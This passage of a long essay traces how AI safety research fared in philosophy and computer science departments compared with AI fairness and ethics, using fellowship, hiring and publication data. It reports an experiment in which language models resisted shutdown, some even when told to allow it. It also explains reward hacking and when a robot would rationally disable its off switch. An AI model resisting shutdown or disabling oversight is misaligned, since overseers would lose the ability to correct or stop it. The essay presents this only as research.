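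Other critics have questioned instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and gain power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a well-known set of theorems on the subject, arguing in part that knowing how an agent would behave under most possible goals tells us little about how it will behave with the goals it has. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) answered critics of their article on how humanity might survive advanced AI. They are sympathetic to the idea that an AI system could want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, much as states seek power without wiping out all their rivals. They say that the strength of the convergence argument is still under investigation.

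Philosophers have also published much more hostile work. The Royal Institute of Philosophy published Alice Crary's lecture "Longtermism is Ideological Cover for the Harms of AI" (longtermism is the view that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority). *AI safety* (2025), in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that some safety measures may make an existential catastrophe more likely. Referees seem to have been willing to accept papers on the topic whatever their conclusions.

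### A fellowship and a special issue

Private money helped bring philosophers to the topic. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, described the field's concepts as still "nebulous" on its *about us* page and thought philosophers were well suited to clarifying them. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000, mostly for a philosophy fellowship but also for a technical workshop and some competition prizes. The fellowship took doctoral students, postdocs and professors, according to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of drafts the fellows posted on a forum for comments.

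The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports that the fellows wrote eighteen papers. The fellows also created a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Kirk-Giannini, a fellow who was already an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark, edited it with the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. The fellowship's guest speakers included well-known philosophers, such as Shelly Kagan and L.A. Paul, and AI researchers from DeepMind and Berkeley.

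This approach gave people with philosophy training, some of whom had philosophy jobs, time to learn a new subject and a respected journal to publish in. It did not require any university to create a post.

Thornley circulated a draft of his theorems on 24 October 2023, a week before the deadline for the special issue. His paper and Thorstad's both appeared in a 22-item issue that also included papers on what AI alignment should aim for. This was very probably the special issue. Without these two papers, the Global Priorities Institute would have had four journal articles on AI risk, all by Bales. Thornley and Thorstad might have published elsewhere. But the six articles are weaker evidence that philosophy journals were open to this work if two of them came through an issue organised by people who were funded to promote the topic.

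The funding did not ensure agreement with the funders' worries. The fellowship's news page lists J. Dmitri Gallow's 2023 draft "Instrumental Convergence?". Cappelen and colleagues cite Gallow for the finding that some traditional versions of the instrumental convergence argument may fail when we know nothing about an AI system's goals.

In *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, Gordon (2025) invited papers for another special issue of *Philosophical Studies*. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, also lists an article on alignment and bargaining that the journal had accepted.

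Herman Cappelen and Simon Goldstein, who were both involved, now work together at the University of Hong Kong. The university's AI & Humanity Lab agreed to host a workshop on testing AI systems in March 2024. Goldstein had written several drafts during the fellowship, including two on how to build agents that accept correction or shutdown.

### Jobs that mention AI

Philosophy departments now advertise many more posts that mention AI. In *AI in the philosophy job market*, Lassiter (2026) searched PhilJobs, the main site for philosophy posts in the English-speaking world, for advertisements that mentioned AI or related terms such as machine learning and robotics. Their share rose from about 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025, with a peak in 2020 and a dip until 2023. He estimates the uncertainty in any one year at 10% to 15% of the count, so the true figure for 2025 is probably between 14% and 18%.

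Many of these are real openings for young philosophers. Junior posts have made up more than half of the AI advertisements since 2015. The last full year in which fixed-term posts outnumbered tenure-track ones was 2016. Hiring has been concentrated in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong.

However, most of these posts may have little to do with catastrophic risk, because an advertisement counts if it asks for somebody who works on AI in ethics, logic or the philosophy of mind. About 11% of the advertisements Lassiter counted, mostly from the earlier years, may not be about AI at all. The figure for 2026 is not yet complete, but one reader commenting on Lassiter's analysis thought the share so far was well over a quarter.

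The same reader had heard from a senior British philosopher whose department wanted to hire in AI because students were asking for a course on it. Another reader advised job-seekers to publish something on AI and return to their own interests once hired. If student demand is driving the hiring, departments are treating AI much like other popular subjects. That helps a philosopher who can teach a broad course on AI, whether or not the department cares about shutdown problems.

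### What this route leaves out

Floridi's 2023 *Call for Papers for American Philosophical Quarterly's special issue* invited papers on the ethics of AI but discouraged "purely historical or speculative articles". A paper about machines that do not exist yet could easily look speculative. A manuscript that seemed unsuitable for this issue could have been ideal for the special issue on AI safety, whose deadline was three months later. *American Philosophical Quarterly* has since accepted a paper on the risks of "digital dystopia" from the Global Priorities Institute's list.

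Because so few journals are suitable, authors depend heavily on a handful of editors. Publication can also be slow. The institute's agenda cites a 2022 version of Thorstad's paper on the singularity, which appeared in a journal two years later. The special issue is dated July 2025, about twenty months after its deadline, but Thornley's paper was accepted in April 2024, just over five months after the deadline, and published online that June.

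Philosophy's preference for arguments over experiments is probably its most serious limit for AI safety. Thorstad's latest paper discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but left it at 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad points out that the task was harmless and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model. He adds that researchers at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut down.

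Schlatter and colleagues published the experiment in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Members of a philosophy department can judge Thorstad's criticism of it themselves, but they would need computer scientists to judge the experiment itself. Thornley expected philosophers to supply conditions and proofs, and to work with machine learning engineers on the training. Working on the training is much riskier for a philosopher without tenure than supplying conditions and proofs.

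## Which safety problems computer science departments took up

Computer science departments have people who can judge experiments like Schlatter's. But a computer scientist who worries about losing control of AI still has to turn that worry into a paper that colleagues recognise. A typical machine learning paper defines a task formally and reports a measured improvement over an existing method. Some safety problems are much easier to put in this form than others.

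### Five problems and their experiments

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, picked out five problems that they thought were "ready for experimentation today". They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and four of the six also reviewed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy that year. They thought that talk of superintelligent machines could become needlessly speculative, so they wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Their running example is a robot that cleans an office:

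- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to check every decision, such as whether a phone on the floor belongs to someone.
- Safe exploration: the robot tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
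- Distributional shift: the robot learned to clean on a factory floor, and its harsh chemicals damage an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests experiments for each problem, and the clearest example is the one for scalable oversight. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers reveal the reward on a random 10% of attempts but score the system on all of them. The baseline is an ordinary algorithm that learns only from that 10%. A better method would also use the attempts with hidden rewards, and learn almost as fast as if it had seen every reward. Researchers could start with balancing a pole on a cart and then move on to Atari games.

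A doctoral student could begin this project without an opinion about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues add that a good solution would probably help reinforcement learning whether or not it mattered for safety. A department could therefore give full credit for the result without sharing the worry that motivated the project.

Side effects are harder to measure. If designers penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, it will also try to stop people from changing them. They could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Another idea is to penalise influence, measured by how much information the robot's actions carry about what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit on that measure. In the suggested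 experiment, an agent moves a block past a different arrangement of vases each time, without being told to avoid them. This gives a clear score, but only for the kinds of damage the experimenter thought to include.

Research on these problems advanced at different speeds. Safe exploration already had a large literature in 2016, whereas most work on reward hacking was theoretical. On side effects, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated worlds. In one, an agent has to reach its destination without doing anything irreversible. The paper also reports some success with inverse reward design, in which the agent treats its stated reward as incomplete.

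Later researchers also questioned the list. A 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues extended it to monitoring and wider systemic effects, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched three of the problems to real cases and looked for difficulties that the original definitions missed.

### The off-switch game

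Amodei and colleagues mention shutdown in a parenthesis, as an interesting problem in its own right, but don't include it among their five problems. Nate Soares and three co-authors had already presented a paper on it, "Corrigibility", at a 2015 workshop of the AI conference AAAI. An agent's utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. Soares and his co-authors looked for a way to alter a given utility function so that the agent would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make the agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

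*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed the starting assumption by modelling a robot that aims to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its options have these expected values:

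- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for a well-informed human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the human will prevent the harmful action, and 0.4 × 10 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot always gains by waiting if the human chooses rationally and the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The human's choice gives the robot information about what she wants, which a switch that went off at random would not. If lightning shut the robot down half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

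The result is weaker when people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. So in this example, the robot waits only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that was 99% sure the action was good would override anyone who erred more than 1% of the time.

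Sometimes we want a robot to keep people from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that was confident and mistaken would treat an adult engineer the same way. Designers can't solve this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be much less useful. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. If the robot had other ways to find out, it might have reason to disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

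The Berkeley paper kept the central question and method of "Corrigibility". Both papers study what incentive an agent has to leave its off switch alone, and neither trains a system. But the Berkeley paper linked the question to inverse reinforcement learning, a problem computer scientists already studied, in which a system infers what someone wants from what they do. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had published on this with Andrew Ng at a leading machine learning conference in 2000. Researchers could now compare methods by how well they learned a person's preferences. Others could also extend the model, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) did by restating it as a standard game of incomplete information.

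The new version, the off-switch game, left out the original aim of making shutdown work whatever the agent's goals were. Its robot already cares about what the human wants and treats her choices as evidence of it. Someone would have to build a robot like that first. Thornley later returned to the original, harder version.

The off-switch game shows that computer science departments don't reject safety research merely because it consists of theorems. Dylan Hadfield-Menell worked on it as a graduate student on a US National Science Foundation fellowship, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also supported the work. Its link to an established learning problem presumably helped, as did Russell's reputation as co-author of a well-known AI textbook, though it is hard to tell which mattered more.

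### Counting the papers

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus up to November 2023 and followed the references of 11 influential papers. They read the 2,783 candidate papers they found, kept 383, and sorted those into eight types of risk.

The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some of their training data is mislabelled. The next largest groups cover a lack of monitoring and badly specified systems. Safe exploration and distributional shift, two of the problems from 2016, have their own categories in the lower half of the ranking. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contains the work closest to MIRI's. It includes papers on corrigibility, on agents that modify themselves or tamper with their own reward, and on existential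 risk.

The review's search method partly explains this ranking. The search could include any paper that mentioned AI and a word beginning with "robust" in its title, abstract or keywords, as many papers on noisy data do. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of corrigibility takes place. The review is still good evidence that academic research on "AI safety" mostly meant reliability.

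The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition that includes security and related concerns. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of AI research. Output rose 312% over the period. ETO used a machine learning model to identify the articles and warns that the model makes mistakes.

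The *AI safety* page of ETO's almanac lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. Seven of the ten most productive organisations were universities, led by Carnegie Mellon with 646 articles, and two were companies. Universities were therefore active in AI safety by this definition, but we can learn little from the total about research on loss of control, because the label also covers many other topics.

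*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, gives the most recent count. It covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2026. NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, putting 2,328 under AI safety, with separate categories for fairness and general reliability. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026.

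The table shows the six largest of the 17 safety topics and five of the smaller ones.

| Topic | What it studies | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
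| Safeguards | Preventing harmful uses and outputs | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems when checking is costly | 164 |
| Scheming and deception | Whether models mislead people | 34 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of ideal agents | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 9 |
| Model organisms | Models trained to misbehave, for study | 5 |

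Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in AI safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the analysis tracked, compared with 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available in 2026. This suggests that ordinary machine learning researchers took up the subject in large numbers. They may have done so because it had become respectable, but language models had also become capable enough to display the problems, which made experiments much easier.

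People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about how much this research helps. Optimists expect its methods to carry over to more capable systems, while sceptics think research with other aims will usually miss the hardest problems. Some of the work would have happened without any concern about safety, because companies want robust products.

### The thin topics

Agent foundations accounts for about 1% of the safety papers at these conferences. That fits the idea that computer scientists accept experiments more readily than theory. But the count exaggerates the difference, because theorists often publish at conferences the analysis doesn't cover, as they did with "Logical Induction" and the 2025 paper on program games. Lawyers and political scientists also have little reason to send governance work to a machine learning conference.

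Papers on control and model organisms are even rarer. Both topics clearly belong in computer science because they rely on experiments with trained models, so poor fit doesn't explain their rarity well. Both topics are new, and the classifier may have put similar papers under monitoring or deception. The analysis also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which contain a large part of safety research.

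Non-profits probably fill some of the gap. Transformer describes Apollo Research and Redwood Research as non-profits that try to do safety research quickly and without commercial pressure. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. An organisation with this concern will probably publish much of its work without waiting for a conference.

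AI companies contribute too, often as collaborators. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of the conference papers, but the company led only 42 of them. Companies may be less dependable on topics that could embarrass them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Nobody seems to have measured how far companies and non-profits fill the gap in work on control or agent foundations.

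### Students and posts

Krueger's recollection that academics saw alignment as "very fringe" needs some qualification. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that only 3% had never heard of AI safety, while 15% were very familiar with it. In a similar survey from 2016, 47% already thought the field should give safety more priority. But respondents may have been thinking of reliable software, and someone could want more of that and still find talk of human extinction strange.

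So many students now apply to the MATS training programme that it is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics in natural language processing had been pushed towards interpretability because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to.

Evidence on hiring is much scarcer. When Saphra spoke to Transformer, she was about to move from a Harvard research institute to a professorship at Boston University, so at least one department was hiring in interpretability. But no one seems to have counted safety posts in computer science as Lassiter counted AI posts in philosophy. Safety posts would be difficult to count, because a department can advertise them as machine learning posts without mentioning safety.

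### Computing cost, model access and fit

Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science is not set up to support training leading models. Krueger said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models, but some company employees report having little more access to them than academics do.

These limits matter most for topics such as control, where researchers may want to know how the most capable models behave and may need to retrain them or look inside them. A department could easily hire someone for this work, but it couldn't give them access to the inner workings of a company's model. The limits affect interpretability less, because researchers can study smaller models that anyone can download.

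Lack of money and poor fit with university departments both limit research with human participants. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another planned a study of how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000, but gave it up after losing a major grant.

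The survey also asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 4, how much various obstacles had kept them from doing such studies. Lack of time and money affected every group, with no significant differences between them. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9 on average, compared with 0.87 for those who study AI in its social setting. They also collaborated across disciplines less than any other group. More funding would therefore remove only some of the obstacles. The uncertainty about methods is not limited to computer science, though, because governance researchers were just as unsure.

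The sample came mainly from one conference, and the people who agreed to be interviewed were probably more interested in human studies than most. But the interviews show how an adviser can affect what a student studies even when money isn't the main problem. One doctoral student's adviser cared mostly about improving benchmark scores. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that seemed important to them while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

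## Why AI fairness and ethics found university homes

Research on fairness in AI draws on computer science, statistics, law, sociology and philosophy, about as wide a mix of fields as research on catastrophic risk. Yet fairness research had two academic conferences of its own by 2018, and universities have been among its main homes. Crossing disciplines therefore can't by itself explain why AI risk research fits no university department, and comparing the two subjects may show what else mattered.

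### One risk score, several disciplines

Some American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. One such tool, Northpointe's COMPAS, scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

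Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings were true and that the second made something like the first unavoidable. The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low-risk.
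- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rated high-risk.

Northpointe defended equal positive predictive values (PPVs), while ProPublica complained about unequal false positive rates. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and half of group A reoffends but only a fifth of group B does.

| | Group A | Group B |
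|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The third row follows from the PPV, since 400 is 80% of 500 and 160 is 80% of 200. A harmless person in group A is therefore four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a harmless person in group B, even though the rating is equally reliable in both groups. The equation holds for any prediction method, including a judge's intuition. When base rates differ, a tool with equal PPVs can have equal error rates only if it never wrongly rates anyone high-risk.

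In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the tool's positive predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, those base rates would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The measured gap was wider because the tool also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended.

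A higher false positive rate means that more of one group's non-reoffenders receive a harsher penalty. American law already had a name for this kind of result, disparate impact. Under this doctrine, which developed largely in employment cases, a rule can be unlawful because it harms one group much more than others, even if nobody intended it to. Chouldechova calculated the effect of a simple sentencing policy in which a judge gives 12 months to everyone rated high-risk and nothing to everyone else. Non-reoffenders would serve an average of 2.4 months in group A and 0.6 months in group B. The 1.8-month difference is the gap in false positive rates (0.15) multiplied by the gap in sentences (12 months).

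The possible remedies also raise legal questions. A designer could keep the PPVs equal and equalise the false positive rates by letting the false negative rates differ, but in Broward County the tool would then have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different high-risk cut-off for each group. A statistician can calculate how many errors of each kind each option would produce, but lawyers are needed to judge whether a court may apply different cut-offs to black and white defendants, and philosophers and legislators to judge which kind of error is worse.

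Criminologists ask how well the data measure reoffending, since the data include only reoffenders who get caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the base rates and error rates are both wrong.

Several disciplines could therefore work on COMPAS, each judging its part by its own standards. Two other teams proved closely related results at about the same time. Legal scholars had already begun to examine algorithms under employment discrimination law, and designers of educational tests had long-standing rules for checking whether a score predicts equally well for different groups. ProPublica had published its data, so anyone with a laptop could analyse the same defendants at little cost (Chouldechova used 6,150 of them). An earlier version of *Fair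 prediction with disparate impact* is dated October 2016, the same year as ProPublica's investigation.

Fairness did better than agent foundations because it addressed a problem that institutions already faced. Chouldechova's result applied to a product that courts were using, and lawyers already had a name for the harm. In 2016 no court or company had to decide what to do about an AI system that resisted its shutdown button. More difficult mathematics doesn't explain the success of fairness, since Chouldechova's equation needs only school algebra and Thornley's shutdown theorems are considerably harder.

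### Conferences and posts

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (now ACM FAccT) first met in 2018. So did the conference on AI, Ethics and Society (AIES), which the computing societies AAAI and ACM run jointly. At the first FAccT meeting, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented "Gender Shades", which measured how the accuracy of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph varied with gender and skin type. Like Chouldechova, they studied software that was already on sale.

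Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) report in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the AI ethics conferences FAccT and AIES had published 942 and 833 papers by July 2025. They knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, so to collect a comparable set of safety papers, they had to extend their earlier literature review with work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints from their websites.

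A fairness researcher in a computer science department could get credit for the interdisciplinary paper itself, because computer scientists count papers at selective conferences towards promotion. A law professor would probably get less credit for it, since law schools mainly count law review articles, but could write about the same risk score for a law review. Our invented candidate in philosophy and computer science had a similar choice of outlets, but no department counted all of them. A fairness scholar can avoid much of this difficulty by specialising, because the legal or statistical half of the subject is large enough for a career.

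Some university units were also broad enough to cover the whole subject. Chouldechova worked at Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College, a school of information systems and public policy. Information schools study how people and organisations use information, and scholars in science and technology studies (STS) examine how technology and society shape each other. Biased risk scores are an ordinary topic for both, as news-ranking algorithms are for communication departments. Nobody seems to have counted the fairness posts in these units, so it is hard to say how many are permanent.

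Atoosa Kasirzadeh's affiliations are a small sign that departments can also accommodate someone who studies both safety and ethics. She lists Google DeepMind and two departments at Carnegie Mellon, Philosophy and Software and Societal Systems.

### Who paid for each field

Differences in funding could also explain the contrast. *Closing the Gap*, a blog post by bradleclerc with rough figures, estimates that outside funders gave AI safety between $110 million and $130 million in 2024, about 60% of it from Open Philanthropy. The post describes the field's main homes as non-profits, such as MIRI and Redwood Research, and teams inside AI companies. Ethics research historically relied on smaller grants from universities, government agencies and foundations, spread over many more institutions.

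A small grant can fund a lot of research at a university, because the department already pays the professor's salary and the grant only has to cover a student or a data set. A donor who wants work that few professors do has to pay people's whole salaries, and a non-profit can hire them without a tenure vote. So the pattern of funding may partly reflect what departments would accept. That funding also made departments less necessary, since a young safety researcher could get a job outside one.

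*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a career might go. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of very capable AI), follows the online forums, and takes a job building language models at a company. The paper identifies four activities that hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. A person could take part in all of these without belonging to a university department, although many participants did belong to one.

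Ahmed and colleagues note that the donors gave sizable sums to academic groups as well as to non-profits and companies. Shazeda Ahmed gave an example in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The FTX Future Fund, a short-lived funder that collapsed with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in 2022, paid for some computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. The professors thought of it as an ordinary grant, she said, and did not look into the ideas behind the money. Like the philosophy fellowship, the grant paid for the time of people who already had posts and created no new posts.

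Not all ethics money went to universities either. Gebru founded an independent institute, DAIR, after leaving Google, and bradleclerc reports that it started with $3.7 million. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced $500 million over five years for a programme called Humanity AI. That is $100 million a year, close to the estimate for all outside funding of AI safety in 2024. But the programme came seven years after the two ethics conferences began, so it can't explain their head start.

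Humanities funders also supported academic work. *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape* (Leonard, 2024) surveys American projects in "critical AI", which analyses AI as a social and technical arrangement and questions the term "AI" itself. Foundations had used money to establish subjects in universities before, as the Sloan Foundation did with cognitive science. In AI safety, the forum post *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, so descriptions of the field as dependent on one donor may already be out of date.

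Funders can also create boundaries that resemble those between departments. bradleclerc imagines a researcher who wants to use interpretability methods to find out how a language model encodes racial bias. In his view, the language of such a project matched none of the 21 research directions in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, nor any of Humanity AI's five areas, which include democracy and labour. He gives no example of a real proposal that failed for this reason, but it is plausible because a grant officer, like a tenure committee, has difficulty judging the half of a project outside their expertise.

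### Two studies of the divide

People in AI safety and AI ethics have argued with each other in public for years, especially since 2023, when open letters and press coverage drew attention to extinction risk. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call this an "apparent conflict" between people mainly concerned with immediate harms and those more concerned with future ones.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the main objection that AI ethics and AI safety researchers each have to the other's work. Ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is already harming. Safety researchers, and engineers more generally, argue that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague to build into a model.

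Roytburg and Miller measured how far apart the two communities were. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They labelled authors as safety, ethics or mixed by the keywords in their papers, then looked at who wrote together among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

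The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts against each of them but only once in the total. For example, 735 collaborations within safety, 568 within ethics and 265 between them would produce all three percentages. The separation is real, since only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one camp if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp.

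But this calculation allows for only two groups, and Roytburg and Miller label 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. They seem either to have left these people out or to have assigned each of them to a side. If they left them out, 83.1% describes only the more specialised half of the network. If they assigned them to sides, some of the collaborations counted as within a camp involve people who work on both subjects. The mixed label is also broad, because an author needs only one keyword from the other list to receive it.

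Their other measures show a smaller gap. Chains of up to five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when labels were randomly assigned in the same network. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps, compared with 52.9% with random labels, so most of this dependence on a few people reflects how researchers in these fields collaborate generally. Many routes between the camps remain when the top 1% are removed. bradleclerc misreads one result as showing that the camps would lose all contact, but that result measures only the share of routes through the removed authors, which is necessarily zero.

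Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. They had a language model read 3,536 papers and score each from 1 to 4 on two scales: how directly it engages with the other field, and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. A paper with less than 3 on both scales counts as "disengaged", and 95.4% of papers did. The other 163 fell into three groups:

- 72 put the two fields' concerns side by side without engaging much with the other field's positions.
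- 59 engaged with the other field and combined its concerns with their own.
- 32 engaged with the other field mainly to reject its approach.

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be in the last group (1.48% against 0.34%). Safety papers were more likely to be in the other two. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field.

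The 95.4% figure is not evidence of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores can't show whether it was deliberate. A paper on noisy data that had no reason to mention discrimination would count as disengaged, as would one that cited the other field in passing. The study also doesn't compare the figure with those for other neighbouring fields, most of whose papers presumably ignore one another too. The scoring is also imperfect, since the researchers' own ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their ratings.

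About 31% of the papers that combined the two fields dealt with moral reasoning, such as whose values an AI system should follow, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None of the combined papers dealt with robustness against attack, although a fifth of disengaged papers did. Some problems may go unnoticed as a result. According to one paper in the collection, methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, so a safety measure in one field can cause the harm that the other field studies.

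The researchers Roytburg and Miller analysed had all published at the same twelve conferences, nine of them general conferences on machine learning or language processing. Many of these researchers presumably worked in computer science departments. Their shared discipline gave them common places to publish, but it was not enough to make them work together.

### Fairness scholars at the margins

Some scholars on the ethics side would object that universities were less welcoming than this history suggests. Jenna Burrell told Hendrix that she knew of many papers about power in the AI industry that were "not really finding a home", and that a conference had rejected one of her own. She and Jacob Metcalf asked other authors for rejected or unpublished work and the reviews it had received, and edited the work into a special issue, First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*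 (2024). Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often complained that a paper was too negative about the community or generalised too much about people.

In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what mainstream computer science venues will publish. We have only the authors' side. Some of the papers may have generalised too much, and most conferences reject most submissions. Even so, the case closely resembles that of the philosophers who needed a special issue for their papers on AI catastrophe.

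The jobs of Hendrix's four podcast guests also fit the objection. Metcalf worked at Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, and Burrell was affiliated with it. Ahmed and Émile Torres held temporary university posts as postdocs. None of the four appeared on the podcast as a tenured professor, though they are a tiny sample.

Researchers who study people rather than models can also lose status within computer science. One student in theoretical AI told Bo and colleagues that she avoided such studies because her own colleagues might dismiss them as women's research. Bo and colleagues compare this with human-computer interaction, which grew out of computer science and engineering, and where scholars had to campaign to get interviews and other qualitative methods accepted. Ethics researchers can also feel outnumbered at events meant for both AI safety and ethics. At a 2026 conference on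 safe and ethical AI, one participant thought the programme still favoured safety because "the safety groups have money and presence".

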